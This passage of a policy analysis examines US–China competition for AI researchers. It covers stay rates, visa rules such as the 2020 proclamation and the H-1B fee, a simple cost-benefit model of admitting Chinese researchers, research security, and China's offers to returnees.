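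The result also depends on which papers one includes. ICLR honors about 4% of its papers with an oral presentation and shows most of the rest as posters. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions supplied about 40% of author affiliations on posters and 30% on oral papers, while American institutions supplied about 30% and 40%. MacroPolo (2019) found a steeper drop at the top of NeurIPS 2018, crediting Chinese-born researchers with about 25% of the upper tier of work but only 9% of the most elite. The comparison is loose because the NeurIPS figures classify authors by origin and the ICLR figures by institution.

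## What the figures imply for talent competition and US immigration policy

People who want the United States to admit more Chinese AI researchers can cite the 87 out of 100 who stayed, while those who want it to admit fewer can cite Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then built a Beijing lab that competes strongly with America's.

The argument for making it easier for Chinese AI researchers to enter and live in the United States depends on four claims. There is good evidence that American labs depend on researchers from China, and fairly good evidence that most of those who come would stay if they could. The evidence is thin that visa rules affect what they choose, and that each one who stays helps the United States more than a returnee's American training helps China.

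### Who else American labs could hire

In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China. In Ma and Yang's Carnegie Endowment study, the equivalent share rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. It rose because the number of Chinese-origin researchers grew so much, even though a smaller proportion of them chose America: 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57%. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described the four-point rise as an increase in "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States", which sounds as if a larger proportion of them were choosing America.

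A large share of the staff doesn't prove dependence, because a lab that loses one applicant may find another, though it would probably have to look abroad. Only 13% of the authors in Ma and Yang's sample earned their first degree in the United States. Even if all of them worked there, they would fill less than 40% of the positions at American institutions. India is not an obvious substitute, since its share of the authors fell by two percentage points after 2022.

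The United States could also train more of its own people. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a Quincy Institute brief, Simon (2026) saw "limited evidence" of additional investment on the scale needed and warned that the country might erode its own capacity without gaining a strategic advantage.

### Who would stay

The 87 researchers who stayed had reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang report that from 2018, Chinese researchers faced long delays in renewing visas, while officials in Washington discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

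But these 87 had settled in America when China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI. Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2026 can go to Moonshot or DeepSeek instead. Damien Ma calls pay at such companies "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), although the article gives no salaries.

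Some people would leave under any visa policy. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Yang had interned at Google and Meta and could have had a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor recalled that Yang expected to regret it for life if he didn't try to start a company. Nothing in the article suggests that a residence permit would have changed his mind. The article dates his return to the end of his doctorate in 2019, four years earlier than Sheehan and Zhuang do.

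### What visa rules can explain

A Chinese student normally enters on an F-1 visa and must convince a consular officer that they intend to go home after their studies. Graduates in science and engineering can then work for up to three years. After that, most need an H-1B visa, which an employer must apply for.

Two presidential proclamations have made this route harder. One from May 2020 suspended the entry of graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which puts civilian research to military use. Another, from September 2025, imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, for one year unless the president extended it. Immigration officials later said the payment didn't apply to people already in the United States who were changing from a student visa, so it fell mainly on companies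 that recruit directly from abroad rather than from American universities. The State Department also tightened screening in June 2025, when it began telling student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public.

*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student article in The Stanford Review, blames the F-1 rule for driving people back to China. The rule may well discourage some applicants, but it doesn't force graduates to leave, and most of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed despite it. The rule is also decades old, so it can't explain a recent change.

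Ma and Yang think China keeps more of its researchers because its AI industry offers more jobs and because the 2020 proclamation and other visa restrictions make it harder to go to America. Based on their figures, if China had kept only 57% of its researchers in 2025, as in 2022, and the rest had gone to the United States, America would have employed about 41% of the authors and China about 34%. In fact, China employed about 41% and America about 34%. Visa rules could have caused the whole difference only if nothing else had made it more attractive to stay in China.

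That is hard to believe, because so much else changed at the same time. The pandemic closed borders in early 2020, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic. China's AI companies were also growing quickly. South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers, more than China does, even though the 2020 proclamation doesn't apply to Koreans.

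The reasons departing scientists give are also inconclusive. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) says that dozens moved in the first half of the year. It mentions poor funding and the lack of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects, but doesn't list visas among the main reasons. But many of the ten were established scientists, who are less likely to have visa trouble than a 22-year-old applying for a doctorate.

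A better test would compare graduates of Chinese universities affected by the 2020 proclamation with graduates of similar unaffected universities, before and after the rule. If the rule matters, the number going to America should have fallen much further in the affected group.

The effect of the newer restrictions is unknown. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers that spring, months before the H-1B payment existed, and many had decided where to study long before that, as IANS notes. Students who stayed away in autumn 2026 might begin to affect the counts in 2027 or 2028.

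### Whether America is training its competitor

The Stanford students also make the main argument for admitting fewer people, although they don't draw that conclusion. They write that many of China's leading AI researchers earned doctorates at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and brought home "the tacit art of doing research", meaning the practical judgment people learn by working beside experts and can't easily get from papers.

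Whether this outweighs the benefit of those who stay depends on the stay rate and on how much each person matters. Let *s* be the share of admitted researchers who stay, *G* the average gain to the United States, relative to China, from each one who stays, and *L* the average loss from each one who goes home. Admitting them improves America's relative position if

*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *L*, or equivalently *L* / *G* < *s* / (1 − *s*).

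*G* includes both the researcher's work in America and the work that China loses. *L* includes only what American training adds, because the researcher would probably have worked on AI in China anyway.

| Share who stay | Where the figure comes from | How costly a returnee must be to cancel the gain from one who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Long-run rate for Chinese doctoral students | 9 times as large |
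| 87% | Sheehan and Zhuang's group | 6.7 times as large |
| 70% | One doctoral student's impression, in KrASIA | 2.3 times as large |
| 30% | DeepSeek's US-affiliated authors | 0.4 times as large |

The DeepSeek figure in the last row isn't a true stay rate, and anyone who applied it to all Chinese students would greatly overstate the downside of admitting them.

Nobody has measured *G* or *L*, and a few exceptional people could dominate both averages. Sheehan and Zhuang found that those who went back tended to be "very high-impact". But a company like Moonshot isn't purely a loss to America, because its models can be downloaded and many American start-ups build on them. At a stay rate near 87%, returnees would have to be extraordinarily valuable to China for the restrictive argument to succeed. At 70% or less, the argument becomes much more plausible, so the stay rate of recent graduates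 matters more than that of the 2019 group.

Restrictions may also stop the wrong people. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the RSIS school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. That would be a poor result for anyone who wants to keep valuable knowledge from reaching China, since the people who know most could still travel.

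### Research security

Other supporters of limits worry about theft. Simon cites a September 2025 report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which accused the Pentagon's research office of failing to protect taxpayer-funded defense research. The argument doesn't require most Chinese researchers to be disloyal, because one person who copied the weights of a frontier model (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) could do more damage than hundreds of honest colleagues could make up for.

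Sheehan concedes part of this, telling KrASIA that "we cannot know what percentage of people are doing economic espionage" before pointing to how much Chinese researchers contribute. Their contribution is a good reason not to exclude them all, but it can't show that the losses from espionage are small. The collapsed prosecutions don't show this either, since a careful spy would never reach court.

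Visas are a crude way to protect secrets, which weakens the security argument. They can't stop an intruder from breaking into a company's network from abroad or an American citizen from taking a bribe. The 2020 proclamation screens people by their past institutions, so it can exclude a mathematician who would never have had access to secrets and admit someone from an unlisted university who later gets access to model weights. Limiting who may handle the weights, regardless of nationality, would address the danger more directly.

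Suspicion of Chinese researchers also does harm. Some told Metz and Tan that they were afraid to leave the United States in case officials refused to let them back in. One of them, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat. (Yao is not the OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent, though their names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.) Google is also American, so the United States did not lose Yao, but Yao might have chosen a Chinese company instead.

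### Whether US visas still matter to China

Hoover Institution's 2026 update says China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States "at an unprecedented scale". Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, takes the update to mean that visa curbs and export controls can't close the gap by themselves. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* states the strongest version of the view that China no longer needs American universities. It says China's frontier AI "is being built by talent that never left the country" and DeepSeek's team was "entirely educated in China". That is an exaggeration, since even the small core group whose degrees Allen checked included two people with foreign doctorates.

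If that is right, it is mainly an argument against restrictions. By a rough estimate from The Economist's figures, only about one in seven Chinese-origin researchers in China are returnees, so cutting off training abroad would not affect most of the workforce, though some returnees, like Yang, contribute far more than a typical researcher. American institutions would lose a source of Chinese-origin researchers, who now hold around two in five of their research posts. China would also keep researchers who would otherwise have left. If every Chinese-origin researcher in Ma and Yang's sample had stayed at home, China would have had about 45% more of them.

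Better training in China also gives the US less reason to worry that it is creating a competitor by educating Chinese students. An American doctorate adds less to the skills a student takes back to China if they could have learned much the same things at Tsinghua. Anyone who argues both that China is self-sufficient and that American universities are building up its AI industry has to explain what those universities still provide.

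### China's offer to returnees and foreigners

Besides high pay, Chinese institutions can offer early promotion. The South China Morning Post reports that the chip scientist Jiang Jianfeng, who left MIT for Peking University, became a doctoral supervisor within 18 months of finishing a PhD, a step that usually takes eight to ten years. Ling Haibin, a computer scientist who created an early plant-identification app, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. The newspaper picked these cases because readers liked them, so they illustrate what China offers but don't show how many people accept.

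Since 15 September 2026, China has also restricted exit for people who breach its export controls, according to The News International. Although this isn't a general travel ban on AI staff, it could stop some of them from leaving if the authorities treat their knowledge as controlled technology. Some of China's retention would then be involuntary, and easier American visas wouldn't help the US recruit those people. The rule took effect too late to affect the 2025 figures.

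Foreigners have been much harder to attract. The Straits Times, carrying a New York Times article from October 2026, reports that over two years China introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, while the Trump administration made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. Yet the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to American-origin ones in China was still 30 to 1 in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. (IANS mistakes it for a count of moves between the two countries.)

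Ma and Yang's sample had about 1,800 Chinese-origin researchers outside China, so the ratio implies at most about 60 American-origin researchers in China. Some of those were probably Chinese citizens who had gone to college in America and returned home. China has had some success recruiting famous foreigners, such as Omar Yaghi, the winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, who joined Tsinghua to lead a research centre that uses AI. But it still competes mostly for its own graduates, while the United States recruits from around the world.

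### What the researchers recommend

Zegart and Johnston consider export controls and spending on computing power "necessary but insufficient". In their policy brief, they call for the United States to compete "much more aggressively" for the world's best researchers and to improve science and mathematics teaching in schools, but they don't propose a specific change to visa law. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI breakthrough*, Zegart and the China scholar Elizabeth Economy also recommend a national computing system for universities and closer partnerships with allies. Sheehan and Zhuang also call for better schools, along with research grants and more certainty about visas.

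The high stay rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found supports Zegart and Johnston's recommendation better than the DeepSeek findings do. Most of DeepSeek's American-trained authors went back to China, and a reader could just as well conclude from this that America should stop training such researchers.

The proposals would also take effect at different speeds. A ten-year-old who gets a better mathematics teacher in 2026 is unlikely to finish a doctorate before the early 2040s. New visa rules could change the number of new doctoral students within a year or two. A national computing system might help those already enrolled, including Chinese students who now have to choose between an American university and a Beijing company that has far more chips.
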